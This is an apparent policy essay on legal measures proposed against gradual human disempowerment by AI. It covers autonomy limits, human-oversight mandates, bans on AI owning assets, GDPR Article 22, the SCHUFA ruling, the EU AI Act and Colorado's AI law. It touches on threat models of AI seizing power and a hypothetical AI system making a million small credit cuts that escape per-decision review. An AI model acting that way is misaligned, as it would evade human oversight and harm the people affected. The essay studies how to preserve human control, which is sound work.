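# Limits on AI autonomy and requirements for human participation: the proposals of the 2025 gradual-disempowerment research

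## What the 2025 research recommends and the reasoning behind it

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over society's main systems, such as the economy, culture and the state, as AI replaces people step by step. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) sets out the idea at length. Earlier work on catastrophic risk from AI mostly dealt with the danger that people might misuse AI, for example in cyberattacks or to build biological weapons, or that an AI system that has its own goals might abruptly seize power. Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower route that doesn't require any AI to seize power. Employers, officials and audiences pick AI over people wherever it does a job better or more cheaply, and enough of these choices leave people with little say over how their societies run.

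Kulveit and colleagues very briefly recommend several kinds of law that might slow gradual disempowerment, but they don't say how any of them would work in practice. A human-participation requirement would make a human take part in a task or decision, even if a machine could do it alone. An autonomy limit would restrict what an AI system may do without human approval in a given domain, such as lending or policing. The other proposals are to stop AI systems from owning property or trading, and to tax the revenue that AI brings in.

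### The measures and their place in the paper

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, condensed the January paper's case to eleven pages for the July 2025 proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). It is a position paper, a format in which authors argue for a view and need not report experiments.

In Section 6 of the long version, Kulveit and colleagues sort remedies into four groups: measuring how far disempowerment has gone, preventing AI from gaining excessive influence, strengthening human influence, and system-wide alignment. Alignment usually means getting a single AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend, which they think will not be enough. Even if every AI system does exactly what some firm or ministry asks of it, the public can still be left powerless if those institutions no longer need the public. Kulveit and colleagues are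 therefore interested in aligning whole systems of people, institutions and machines.

The legal and tax proposals take up two short bullet points in section 6.3, in the group on preventing excessive AI influence. One is regulation that would mandate human oversight of critical decisions, limit AI autonomy in specific domains, and restrict AI systems from owning assets or taking part in markets. The other is progressive taxes on AI-generated revenue. Neither bullet specifies the decisions, the domains, the tax rates or the enforcing authority.

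"Gradual Disempowerment" is mostly a diagnosis, so the brevity of its recommendations is understandable. It states that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, and it treats limits on AI influence as stopgaps. Anyone who wants to use the two bullets has to work out nearly everything else, which requires knowing what the measures are for.

### The argument, premise by premise

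Kulveit and colleagues divide their argument into six claims. They start from the claim that economies, governments and cultures mostly produce what people want, but nothing in the nature of these systems guarantees that they will continue to. Governments have seized property and revoked rights, and ideologies have driven people to genocide. Such changes have sometimes taken only a few years.

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that these systems serve human interests partly because of explicit action, such as voting and choosing what to buy. The rest comes from implicit alignment, the tendency of economies and states to serve people because they need people's labour, taxes and cooperation. The paper adds that the importance of implicit alignment is hard to recognise because nobody has ever seen its absence. Even the worst regimes of the past needed people to farm, fight and keep records. This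 left people some influence, and the regimes eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs.

Consumer spending shows how the explicit and implicit parts are connected. Firms make what households will pay for, and most households pay out of wages. Labour's share of GDP, the part of national income that goes to workers, therefore matters for fairness and also determines how much of the economy's output follows the wishes of ordinary buyers. If that share falls close to zero and the owners of automated firms receive the rest, everyone keeps the right to choose between products, but the right is worth very little because production follows the owners' demand. The state could give people money to restore their spending, but their spending power would then depend on the state, a danger that "Gradual Disempowerment" also warns about.

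Taxes have a similar effect in politics. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' earnings has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that one funded mainly by taxes on AI profits will have little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented. The paper's starkest example is armed force. Soldiers can refuse a ruler's order to fire on a crowd, but a ruler with autonomous weapons doesn't have to worry about refusal.

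The third claim is that if these systems come to rely less on human labour and thought, people will lose both explicit and implicit influence over them. The argument depends on AI becoming a competitive substitute for people in almost every role, including artist and companion, which is a forecast about technology that political reasoning cannot establish. A reader who expects AI to remain mostly a complement to human work can accept the argument up to this point but no further.

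Humans can lose influence even if nobody wants them to. According to the lay summary that accompanies *Position*, decision-makers at all levels will face pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who resist will eventually lose their places to those who do not. For example, a firm that keeps its human staff on principle has higher costs than its rivals and eventually loses customers. This is probably the best reason to put the limits into law rather than leave them to conscience, because a law can bind all the competitors in a country at once.

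The next two claims describe what makes the problem worse. The first is that where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI helps those seeking the rewards pursue them more effectively. The second is that the systems affect one another. Voters might try to use the state to protect their economic position, but companies that gain from automation have a motive to lobby against such protection and sway public opinion, and they have more money to do so as their profits grow. This affects the recommendations in section 6.3, which include regulation, taxes, and cultural norms that support human agency and oppose overly autonomous AI. The regulation and taxes have to come from the state, which is one of the systems that may not keep serving people's interests.

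In the sixth claim, people end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes" and may no longer be able to secure even their own subsistence. "Gradual Disempowerment" calls this an existential catastrophe and says it could plausibly end in extinction. The case for the measures does not depend on extinction, because someone who expects people to end up comfortable but powerless may still want to prevent that outcome.

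### Evidence from states that do not need their citizens' taxes

Rentier states, which are funded mainly by a resource such as oil and so depend less on their citizens' taxes, are the closest thing to a historical test of how much states' good behaviour comes from needing people. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, April 2025), a series of essays, builds its whole case on this comparison. Economists speak of a resource curse because countries rich in natural resources tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with mixed economies. Drago and Laine attribute this to incentives. They argue that a government funded by natural resources gains nothing by building schools, and that one funded by AI companies would be in the same position.

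They also suggest watching how much state revenue comes from taxes on AI companies. If rich countries begin to rely on these taxes as oil states rely on oil, the curse is taking hold. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the average revenue of OECD states in 2022, whereas oil brings in about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia.

Drago and Laine acknowledge that oil states do not all behave alike. They quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, have had long-lived autocrats, and drew slightly more than $8,000 per head in resource income between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109 over the same years, and most of the population stayed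 in abject poverty. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to the threats that rulers face, because a credible danger of revolt can push an autocrat into building a welfare state. Norway, by contrast, did well because it had a stable democracy and a competent bureaucracy before it found oil.

A government that stops needing its people's taxes may still treat them decently if it fears them or if strong institutions constrain it. Drago and Laine doubt that either would protect people in many countries. They expect surveillance and autonomous drones to make revolt much easier to put down, and few countries have institutions like Norway's. They also point out that oil states still need some people to run the wells, the army and the ministries, so the comparison with these states may understate the effect of AI.

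Retired people are also a difficult case for the argument. Few employers need them, yet politicians court them because they vote and many own property. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in countries that still need everybody else, and that the institutions protecting them developed under that need. That answer is reasonable, but nobody can check it against a society that needs no one. The record supports a weaker claim than the paper's boldest passages make. The need for people is one of several supports for decent government, and it is risky to remove it and rely on the others.

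### Presence, veto and dependence

If dependence is this important, the kind of participation a law secures matters too. Human participation varies in strength. Presence means that a person is involved, veto means that a person can stop the outcome, and dependence means that the system cannot function without people's willing cooperation.

A bank might use an AI model to decide on loan applications in a country where the law requires a human loan officer to approve every refusal. One officer gets through several hundred files a day, and for each she sees the applicant's name, the model's recommendation and a button. She is present in the process, and her signature is on every refusal as the law requires, but it would be there whether she studied each file or rubber-stamped the model's recommendation without examining it.

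To give its human reviewer a veto, the bank would have to show her the whole file, give her time to read it, and not punish her for overruling the model. A wrongly refused applicant would then have a chance of getting the decision reversed. But the bank still wouldn't need her. It could replace her the next day if she overruled the model too often or asked for more money, because the job requires little more than a valid signature.

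Before the model arrived, the bank depended on its loan officers because it had no other way to judge borrowers. If they had walked out, lending would have stopped, so no statute was needed to make management take some account of what they wanted, and perhaps of what they thought was fair to customers.

A legal requirement also creates some dependence on the officers, because lending would halt if every officer in the country refused to sign. The harder the officers are to replace, the more leverage they have, so a licensing rule that let only trained people sign would give them more, at some cost to borrowers. But the leverage lasts only as long as the law, and the bank always has a reason to press for repeal.

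The gap is wider in the military. Suppose a human must authorise every lethal strike. That person has a veto, but if all their subordinates are machines, one general or president can do what used to take thousands of willing soldiers. Drago and Laine expect control over AI armies to become more centralised for this reason. A government could fully comply with an oversight rule while power passed to a handful of people, so it matters a good deal which humans the rule puts in charge.

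By these definitions, the laws and taxes proposed in section 6.3 look weaker than the argument for them. Oversight of critical decisions gives people presence, or a veto if lawmakers draft it well. Autonomy limits give them a veto in the chosen domains. Restrictions on ownership keep legal title in human hands, and taxes raise money. The paper is mainly about firms and governments ceasing to depend on people, but none of these measures makes them need people they could otherwise do without, except in the limited sense that the bank needs a signature.

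### The remedies in The Intelligence Curse

Drago and Laine focus directly on powerful organisations' dependence on people. Their diagnosis is close to that of Kulveit and colleagues, whom they cite. They argue that these organisations look after people because people bring in money and can threaten the organisations' hold on power. AI that replaces labour weakens the first motive and may weaken the second. They conclude that "institutional solutions alone won't be stable", for two reasons. First, the incentives may already be shifting while legislators are still working on the new institutions, through a slow fall in labour's share of income or something as abrupt as a coup. Second, any institutions that do get built would have to survive when the powerful gain nothing by keeping them.

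*The Intelligence Curse* proposes a programme with three parts: avert, diffuse and democratise. Averting means building defences against AI-enabled catastrophes, from screening orders of synthetic DNA to hardening old software. The paper recommends this partly for its own sake and partly because a catastrophe would give governments a reason to centralise control of AI. Diffusing means spreading AI widely, in forms that make people more productive. Democratising means strengthening institutions through campaign finance reform, laws against corruption, faster courts and legislatures, and tools such as the "digital advocates" it credits to Kulveit and Douglas, which would help policymakers learn what a population values.

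Drago and Laine's plan depends mostly on diffusion. In the short term, they want developers to build tools that need human direction instead of AI agents, which pursue a task over many steps and act through tools, accounts or payments. Their model for the human role is the chief executive, who matters to a company even if someone else there is better at each part of the job. This stage is meant to prolong the time in which states and companies have what Drago and Laine call "unlegislated incentives to care about humans". They accept that in the long term few people will be able to compete with AI on ability. They hope that by then ownership will have spread, and that each person will have agents fitted closely to his or her own judgement and local knowledge. The agents would earn income for that person, whom the state would tax.

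The proposal is attractive because a bank that needs its loan officers will listen to them without an inspector forcing it to. But Drago and Laine concede several problems. They write that there are reasons to think full agents will outperform systems that divide the work between people and machines in the long run. Keeping people in the loop will then cost a firm money, and only a subsidy or a law will make it continue, so the proposal would again depend on the institutions that the technology was supposed to make unnecessary. They also expect augmentation to raise the returns to talent. They argue that if only a gifted few remain useful, states will still invest in people to find them. That may be true of schooling, but it leaves everyone else with little bargaining power, and Drago and Laine expect the greater inequality to push towards concentrated power.

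The other difficulty is that Drago and Laine's programme needs time, and nobody can promise how much it will get. They thought that human advantages would last "at least a few years", relying in part on METR, an organisation that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete by how long they take humans. At the pace of early 2025, when that length was doubling about every seven months, they estimated that AI was almost seven years away from completing month-long tasks with 80 per cent reliability, but they warned that progress would very likely speed up. Doubling every four months would cut the estimate to about four years. Vague tasks that require a lot of context may well take longer, as Drago and Laine expected.

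Some of the evidence in "Gradual Disempowerment" also qualifies its pessimism about institutions. The paper acknowledges that governments and cultures have a great deal of inertia, and it cites a finding by Masi and Ricciuti that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, while states that were already fairly democratic did not. If this carries over to AI, rules that legislators adopt early, while people are still useful, are more likely to work than rules adopted late. Technology that keeps people productive and laws that protect their position would then support each other, with the technology giving the laws time to become established.

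Drago and Laine follow this logic in one place where they are stricter than Kulveit and colleagues, whose section 6.3 mentions only restrictions. As secondary accounts report, Drago and Laine propose a complete ban. In two sentences among their policies for diffusion, they ask policymakers to ban AI systems from owning any assets, owning shares, sitting on a board of directors or serving in a company's top management. They admit that this "sounds silly now", but they want the principle in place before AI systems are good enough for companies to want to delegate such roles to them. They do not explain how anyone would enforce the ban, or what would happen if a company's human chief executive did whatever an AI system recommended.

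### What any such rule must settle

Lawmakers would have to settle five questions to turn one of these proposals into a statute. The loan officer's case shows what depends on each.

1. Whom the rule binds. An AI system cannot pay a fine or go to prison, so the duty has to fall on a person or an organisation. It could be the developer that built the model or the deployer, the person or organisation that puts an AI system to use and answers for it. Here the deployer is the bank. If the bank buys its decisions from an outside firm, the rule has to settle which of them is responsible.

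2. Which acts it covers. A rule about refusals does not touch the interest rate, the credit limit, or the choice of whom to invite to apply. A bank that finds human review expensive could approve nearly everyone and set terms that most of the unwanted applicants will turn down.

3. The threshold. If every refusal needs an officer, the volume encourages rubber-stamping. If only loans above a certain sum need one, most applicants get no human judgement at all, and the bank has a reason to split large loans into small ones.

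4. What counts as proof of compliance. A signature proves presence. To show that the officer had a working veto, an inspector would also need to know what she saw, how long she had and how often she overruled the model. Proof of this kind costs more, and the rule has to put the burden of producing it on somebody.

5. The sanction. If the fine is smaller than the wages that the bank saves by breaking the rule, the bank can treat it as a running cost. Voiding a refusal that no one reviewed would give the applicant a reason to complain, and so would help with detection as well.

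A rule can specify all five points and still guarantee only that a human is present, so the kind of participation it protects has to be considered separately. Section 6.3 neither completes the five points nor specifies the kind of participation. It uses "critical" without setting a threshold and "specific domains" without listing them. The ban in *The Intelligence Curse* defines the acts it covers more clearly, and its threshold is zero, since it would apply to any asset and any share. But Drago and Laine do not specify the proof required, the sanction, or whether the offender would be the developer, the deployer or whoever transferred the property. The tax is the least developed of the proposals. It would be progressive, with a rate that rises with the amount taxed, but Kulveit and colleagues do not specify who would pay it or how a tax office would separate AI-generated revenue from the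 rest of a company's income.

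## Which decisions would count as critical

A law that reserves critical decisions for people needs a test for which decisions are critical, and Kulveit and colleagues don't supply one. Lawmakers could plausibly base the test on how badly a decision can hurt one person, whether it can be undone, how many people it affects, or whether it changes who holds power. These criteria would give different results even in fairly ordinary cases.

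| Decision | Severity for one person | Irreversibility | Number of people | Effect on power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a patient an organ transplant | Critical | Critical | Not critical | Not critical |
| Deleting one customer's stored photographs for good | Borderline | Critical | Not critical | Not critical |
| Rebalancing a national power grid each minute | Not critical | Not critical | Critical | Not critical |
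| Moving a constituency boundary by a few streets | Not critical | Borderline | Borderline | Critical |
| Cutting one credit card limit by $200 | Not critical | Not critical | Not critical | Not critical |

### Four tests and their hard cases

The most familiar test is how severely a decision affects one person, and most existing law relies on it. But the same decision affects people differently. A $60 fine annoys most drivers but leaves a few without groceries for a week. A rule based on the actual effect would require the deployer to know each driver's finances before it knows whether a human must review the case, while a rule based on the effect on a typical driver would not protect the poorest. Hiring raises another problem. One employer's rejection does an applicant little harm while she can apply to others, but if most employers buy the same screening model, its rejections can shut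 her out of her trade even though no single employer has made a severe decision.

Irreversibility is the best reason to require approval in advance, since a later review can't help someone who has already died or been deported to danger. As a general test it is too broad, because even sending an email is irreversible. It is also too narrow, because reversing a decision doesn't always undo its effects. A bank can reverse its refusal of a mortgage, but by then another buyer may have the house. A tax office that lets an AI system choose its audits may renew the arrangement every year, thinking each renewal reversible, but after ten renewals it may have no auditors left who could take the work back.

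A test based on how many people a decision affects would cover power grids, traffic lights and search rankings, where one adjustment affects millions. Most of those adjustments are trivial, and many happen too fast for anyone to approve. The test would also leave out a lethal strike on one person.

A test based on how a decision affects who holds power would be closest to what worries Kulveit and colleagues. It would cover the appointment of judges and army officers, the drawing of electoral boundaries, and perhaps the way a pension fund votes its shares. Moving a boundary by a few streets can decide who wins a seat, even though it does no resident an injury that a court would compensate. But nearly every large decision shifts power a little, and the officials who apply the test may gain from reading it narrowly. There is also no scale for measuring these shifts. Kulveit and colleagues list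 the tipping points at which human influence becomes "critically compromised" among the questions that still need research. A legislature could avoid measuring power by replacing the test with a list of particular offices and procedures.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on them or affect them "similarly significantly". The preamble's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where a firm relies on a contract or on consent, it must still let the person obtain human intervention,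 put their case and contest the result.

The word "solely" gives firms an obvious way out. They can put a person, or another company, between the machine and the outcome. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with the use of another company in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a German agency that sells lenders a score for how likely someone is to repay. A lender turned down a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked how her score was calculated, SCHUFA described its method in broad terms, withheld the weights as a trade secret, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

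The Court held that the score was a decision under Article 22. The regulation doesn't define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability. It relied on a finding by the German court that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The Court reasoned that if the score were only a preparatory act, the agency would owe people no explanation because it had made no decision, and the bank couldn't give one because it didn't know how the agency had worked out the score.

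As Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, pointed out, the score counts as a decision because of a factual finding about how lenders behave. The same score could therefore be a decision at a bank that nearly always follows it but only information at a bank that often doesn't. An agency can't tell which by inspecting its own software. This makes compliance awkward, but it is sensible because a score's influence on an outcome does depend on what the recipient does with it. If the loan officer in the earlier example signs nearly all the recommendations she gets from an outside agency, Article 22 may still apply to the agency despite her signature.

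Article 22 still applies only to decisions about individuals. The Court describes the article's purpose as protecting individuals against the risks that automated processing poses to their rights and freedoms. An AI system that allocates a city's budget, picks a company's suppliers or chooses which factory to close may affect thousands of people without making the kind of decision about any of them that Article 22 requires.

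### The list in Annex III

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems by intended use instead of judging decisions one by one. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The essential services area covers credit scoring, public benefits, and life and health insurance. Article 14 requires developers to design these high-risk systems so that people can oversee them.

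This list is wider than Article 22. It includes safety components of electricity and water supply, whose failure could endanger many people at once, and systems meant to influence how people vote, which could threaten the distribution of power. But it omits most of the decisions by which companies direct an economy, such as investment, procurement and pricing (apart from some insurance). The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover the autonomous weapons that are Kulveit and colleagues' starkest example.

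A developer can also argue that its system falls in a listed area but poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment. SCHUFA made much the same argument about its scores. The Act doesn't allow this exemption for systems that profile individuals, so credit scoring stays on the list, but a system that summarises evidence or sorts files without profiling anyone may qualify. Developers initially decide for themselves whether the exemption applies.

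### Colorado's "consequential decision"

Colorado passed the first comprehensive AI statute of any American state in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The original act required developers and deployers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination in "consequential decisions". It covered eight fields, including employment, housing, lending and legal services (Cahill, *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, 2026). Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, and the federal Justice Department joined on its side. On 27 April a magistrate judge approved an agreement that suspended enforcement, legislators introduced a replacement four days later, and the governor signed it on 14 May (Mondaq, *Colorado AI Law In Flux*, 2026).

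The new act dropped the duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), but it kept the idea of a consequential decision. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines this as a decision about a consumer's access to, eligibility for or pay in education, employment, residential property, financial services, insurance, health care, or essential government services. The definition no longer covers legal services. It also includes prices and other terms that are likely to "effectively deny" someone access. On this point it is better drafted than Article 22, because it would cover a bank that approves unwanted applicants on terms they can't accept.

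Other parts of the definition are much narrower than they look. It excludes advertising, search and content moderation, and so leaves out most of the ways AI could affect culture. California's comparable rules, which also apply from January 2027, exclude behavioural advertising too, according to Mondaq's *CPPA Adopts ADMT, Cybersecurity And Risk Assessment Regulations*. Government services are on Colorado's list, but the state's Department of Law wrote in October that the act doesn't apply to state and local governments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). The department only encourages them to comply. A state agency could therefore use a model to cut off someone's benefits, a kind of decision the legislature considered consequential, without owing that person anything under the act.

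A consequential decision doesn't require human involvement beforehand, either. Someone who has suffered an adverse outcome may ask for a human review, but the deployer must offer one only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which falls well short of mandatory oversight.

The act applies only where the machine's output "materially influences" the decision, and most of the lobbying has been about those words. Under the statute, the output need only affect the outcome and be more than a trivial factor in it. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, asked for something closer to California's rule, which applies when technology will "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making. The department's August draft offered two possible standards. According to Mondaq's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules For Its AI And Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026), both would presume material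 influence where a decision-maker had seen a score and the outcome agreed with it, unless the deployer could show otherwise. This resembles the reasoning in SCHUFA, except that the burden of proof falls on the firm. National Law Review's *Revised Draft Rules for the Colorado ADMT Act and Conversational AI Act* (2026) reports that the October draft kept a presumption but moved closer to California's standard.

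Colorado adopted final rules in November 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days after the rules were adopted to seek an injunction, and the attorney general can't enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on that motion.

### A million small changes

The last row of the table, the $200 cut in a card limit, is not critical on any of the four tests. Suppose that a bank has a million cardholders with an average limit of $5,000, and that its AI system lowers every limit by $200 overnight. Each customer loses 4 per cent of his or her available credit, and most won't notice. Together they lose

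1,000,000 × $200 = $200 million.

If a human executive proposed to withdraw $200 million of credit from the public, the bank's board would expect to be told. Here nobody has decided to do this, at least not as a single question.

Lowering the individual threshold doesn't help much. If a rule required human approval for any change of $1,000 or more, the system could still move just under $1 billion by changing each of the same customers' limits by $999. The amount that can escape review is roughly the individual threshold multiplied by the number of people, so it grows with the size of the deployer. AI makes this worse by making small adjustments cheap, whereas a bank that had to pay an employee to reconsider each limit wouldn't reconsider a million of them just to change each by $200.

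Colorado's definition would probably not apply to these cuts, since losing 4 per cent of a card limit hardly amounts to being denied credit. A European customer could argue that a lower limit changes her contract and so has a legal effect. If she won, she could contest only her own $200 cut, and few people would bother to complain about that amount. Even if a million customers won, nobody would have to review the combined $200 million. Annex III works better here because it lists systems that assess creditworthiness, however small their individual decisions are. But it does not list a supermarket chain's purchasing system, which could shift $200 million from local farms to a foreign supplier one small order at a time.

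These laws fail here because they test each decision for significance before adding up any effects. That is reasonable in a law against unfair treatment, where trivial harms to a million people don't amount to one grave wrong. But small losses of influence do add up. Kulveit and colleagues think human influence may disappear through "the cumulative effect of many smaller shifts", so a rule meant to preserve it needs a way to count them.

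### Thresholds on totals, and approval of policies

One fix is to set the threshold on the total change. The law could require human approval once a system has changed credit limits by a total of $50 million within thirty days, which in the example would stop it after 250,000 accounts. The total should count increases and decreases alike. Otherwise, a system that raised half of the limits by $200 and lowered the other half by the same amount would show a net change of zero, although it had moved $100 million of credit from one set of customers to another.

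The law would need an annual limit as well as a monthly one, because the $200 million spread evenly over a year is less than $17 million a month and never reaches the monthly threshold. It would also have to specify whose changes to add together. If ten banks, each with 100,000 customers, use the same vendor's model, each bank moves $20 million and none needs approval, even though the model has moved $200 million in total. Adding up the changes by vendor would solve this, provided that the banks had to report their totals to the vendor or to a regulator.

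Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much AI systems spend without supervision and the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems. A legislature could use figures like these to decide where to set its thresholds. They can't replace approval, though, because at the level of a whole economy there is no single proposal to accept or reject.

The other fix is for people to approve the policy and let the system decide individual cases. The bank's risk committee might authorise the system to change limits by up to $200, for stated reasons, and up to a stated total. The committee would have weeks to consider the question that matters here, whether the bank should withdraw this much credit and from whom, while a reviewer of individual cases has seconds for each of a million. Governments already work this way when a parliament sets tax rates and officials apply them.

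The rule is weak because a committee can't read a machine-learning model's policy, which is whatever the model does with the data. The committee can approve a description, which may be wrong, or the results of a trial on past customers, which may not hold for future ones. It could also approve a policy such as "set limits to maximise profit", which satisfies the rule but leaves everything to the model. To prevent this, the law would have to require limits that an outsider can check, such as a maximum total and a breakdown of which groups gain and lose.

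Approval would also have to lapse when the system changes. Senate Bill 26-189 already requires developers to notify deployers of any "material update", meaning one likely to affect a system's outputs in a way that matters for its intended use. Any update that meets this definition could also trigger a new vote.

Policy approval does not help a customer whose limit the system cut because it confused him with somebody else. He needs a person to look at his file. Policy approval also gives a few committee members control over decisions that many loan officers used to influence, so a legislature that relied on it alone would keep human control but leave it with fewer people. On balance, approving policies with a cap on the total seems the better answer to the aggregation problem, combined with review of individual cases to catch errors.

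### Who draws the list, and how it changes

Several bodies shaped Colorado's definition. The governor convened the Colorado AI Policy Work Group (2026), which produced a draft whose entries on education, lending and housing closely resemble those in the act. The legislature then passed the act and left the attorney general to clarify it. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, anyone could comment on the proposed rules from August until the hearing in October, but companies that build or use these systems have more reason than anyone else to do so. By the October draft, the standard for material influence had moved closer to what CCIA wanted. This fits the lobbying that Kulveit and colleagues expect, though it doesn't prove that CCIA's comments caused the change.

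The European Commission can add uses to Annex III of the EU's AI Act without new legislation, and it must review the list every year. Before adding a use, it must consider factors including how many people the use could harm and how easily the outcome could be reversed. It can only add uses within the eight existing areas, so if AI systems took over corporate investment, listing that use would require new legislation.

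With a short fixed list, everyone knows which decisions are covered. xAI complained that the 2024 act left terms such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system" to be defined by later rulemaking, which is a fair objection from a company facing penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. A short list also gives reviewers fewer cases and more time for each. It is also hard to weaken without people noticing. Anyone who compares Colorado's two acts can see that legal services were removed, whereas a regulator can narrow a phrase like "materially influence" in ways that only specialists will follow.

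The case for a general standard is that legislators can't foresee which tasks AI will take on, and that companies will rearrange their work to stay off any list. The SCHUFA ruling is good evidence for this. A list written when the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016 would very likely have included a lender's refusal of a loan but not another company's calculation of the credit score. Because the regulation left "decision" undefined, the Court could extend the term to the scoring, which in practice settled the outcome. But OQ lodged her complaint in October 2018 and the Court didn't rule until December 2023, which is a long wait for a definition if AI systems are taking on new tasks every few months.

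A general standard suits decisions that injure identifiable people, because those people have a reason to sue, which lets judges apply the standard to new cases. Decisions that shift power often have no such victim, which is a reason to put them on a fixed list: judicial and military appointments, electoral boundaries, the use of force, and public budgets above a certain size. The list would still need revision. Legislators could let a regulator add entries but reserve the power to remove them for themselves, so a government that wanted to let a model choose judges would need a public vote in the legislature.

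## What human oversight must consist of and how it could be checked

A legislature that lists its critical decisions must also specify what the human reviewer has to do, or a signature alone on each decision will satisfy the law. To examine an application properly, the loan officer in the earlier example needs the applicant's full file and some knowledge of where the model tends to go wrong. She also needs the competence to judge a borrower without the model, and enough time to do so. She needs the authority to refuse the model's recommendation, and her employer must not penalise her for refusing.

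Failing to meet one condition can make the other four ineffective. An experienced officer with the whole file can't examine it in 20 seconds, and an officer who has an hour for each file will stop overruling the model if every disagreement lowers her bonus. The penalty may be small and unintended. If agreeing with the model takes one click but disagreeing takes a written explanation, each disagreement puts her further behind with her work.

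### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for overseeing high-risk systems between developers and deployers. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists the developers' duties as they stood on 27 July 2026, and its *Article 26* lists the deployers'. Together, these duties meet some of the five conditions much better than others.

| Condition | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
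|---|---|---|
| Information | Under Article 14, reviewers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and interpret its output | Whether reviewers see the file behind the output |
| Competence | Under Article 26, deployers must choose people with the necessary competence and training | How anyone would test their competence |
| Time | Under Article 26, deployers must give reviewers the "necessary support" | Any minimum time or maximum caseload |
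| Authority to refuse | Under Article 14, reviewers must be able to override the output or stop the system; under Article 26, deployers must give them authority | Whether a manager may reverse the reviewer's decision |
| No penalty for refusing | Nothing | Bonuses, targets and dismissal |

The most serious omission is an explicit requirement that officers have enough time to do the work. A court might read "necessary support" as including enough hours, but Article 26 also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its resources. A bank that gives each officer 1,200 files a day could argue that it is using this freedom. Neither article protects an officer whose employer thinks she refuses too often.

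Article 14 requires the developer to enable reviewers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too heavily on a system's output. But awareness doesn't give reviewers more time, and the deployer controls their caseloads and targets. Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias. A developer could put a warning on the screen, and the deployer could then set a pace too fast for anyone to act on it.

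The strictest rule in Article 14 concerns remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement if they consider it disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a wrong match is most likely to lead to detention.

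Some deployers must also describe their oversight to the authorities. Article 27, as given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. Before first using a high-risk system, they must assess its effect on fundamental rights, describe how they will carry out human oversight, and send the results to the market surveillance authority. An inspector visiting a bank could then compare the description with what the officers actually do, but the bank does not have to show that its oversight works.

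None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that fall under the EU safety laws in Section A of Annex I. The regulation's preamble attributes the postponement to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Under the regulation, companies also no longer have a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI, only to take measures to support that understanding, although Article 26 still requires competent reviewers for high-risk systems. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has a guideline on Article 14, but nobody can know how strictly authorities will read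 words like "necessary" until the duties apply.

Article 14 also has a narrower purpose than the proposal in *Gradual Disempowerment*. It is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If a bank could show that a handful of reviewers reduced those risks as effectively as several hundred would, it would have no reason under the Act to employ the larger number.

### How well people review machines

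The evidence on whether people can do this work is discouraging. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 documents from around the world, 23 of them laws or bills. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen rely on the discretion of the official whom the algorithm advises, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green argues that research gives little support to any of these approaches.

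In some of the failures he describes, people defer to the algorithm. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct at three times the actual rate. In other cases, people overrule algorithms and make things worse. American judges often reject a risk tool's recommendation to release a defendant, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. In at least one encouraging case, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

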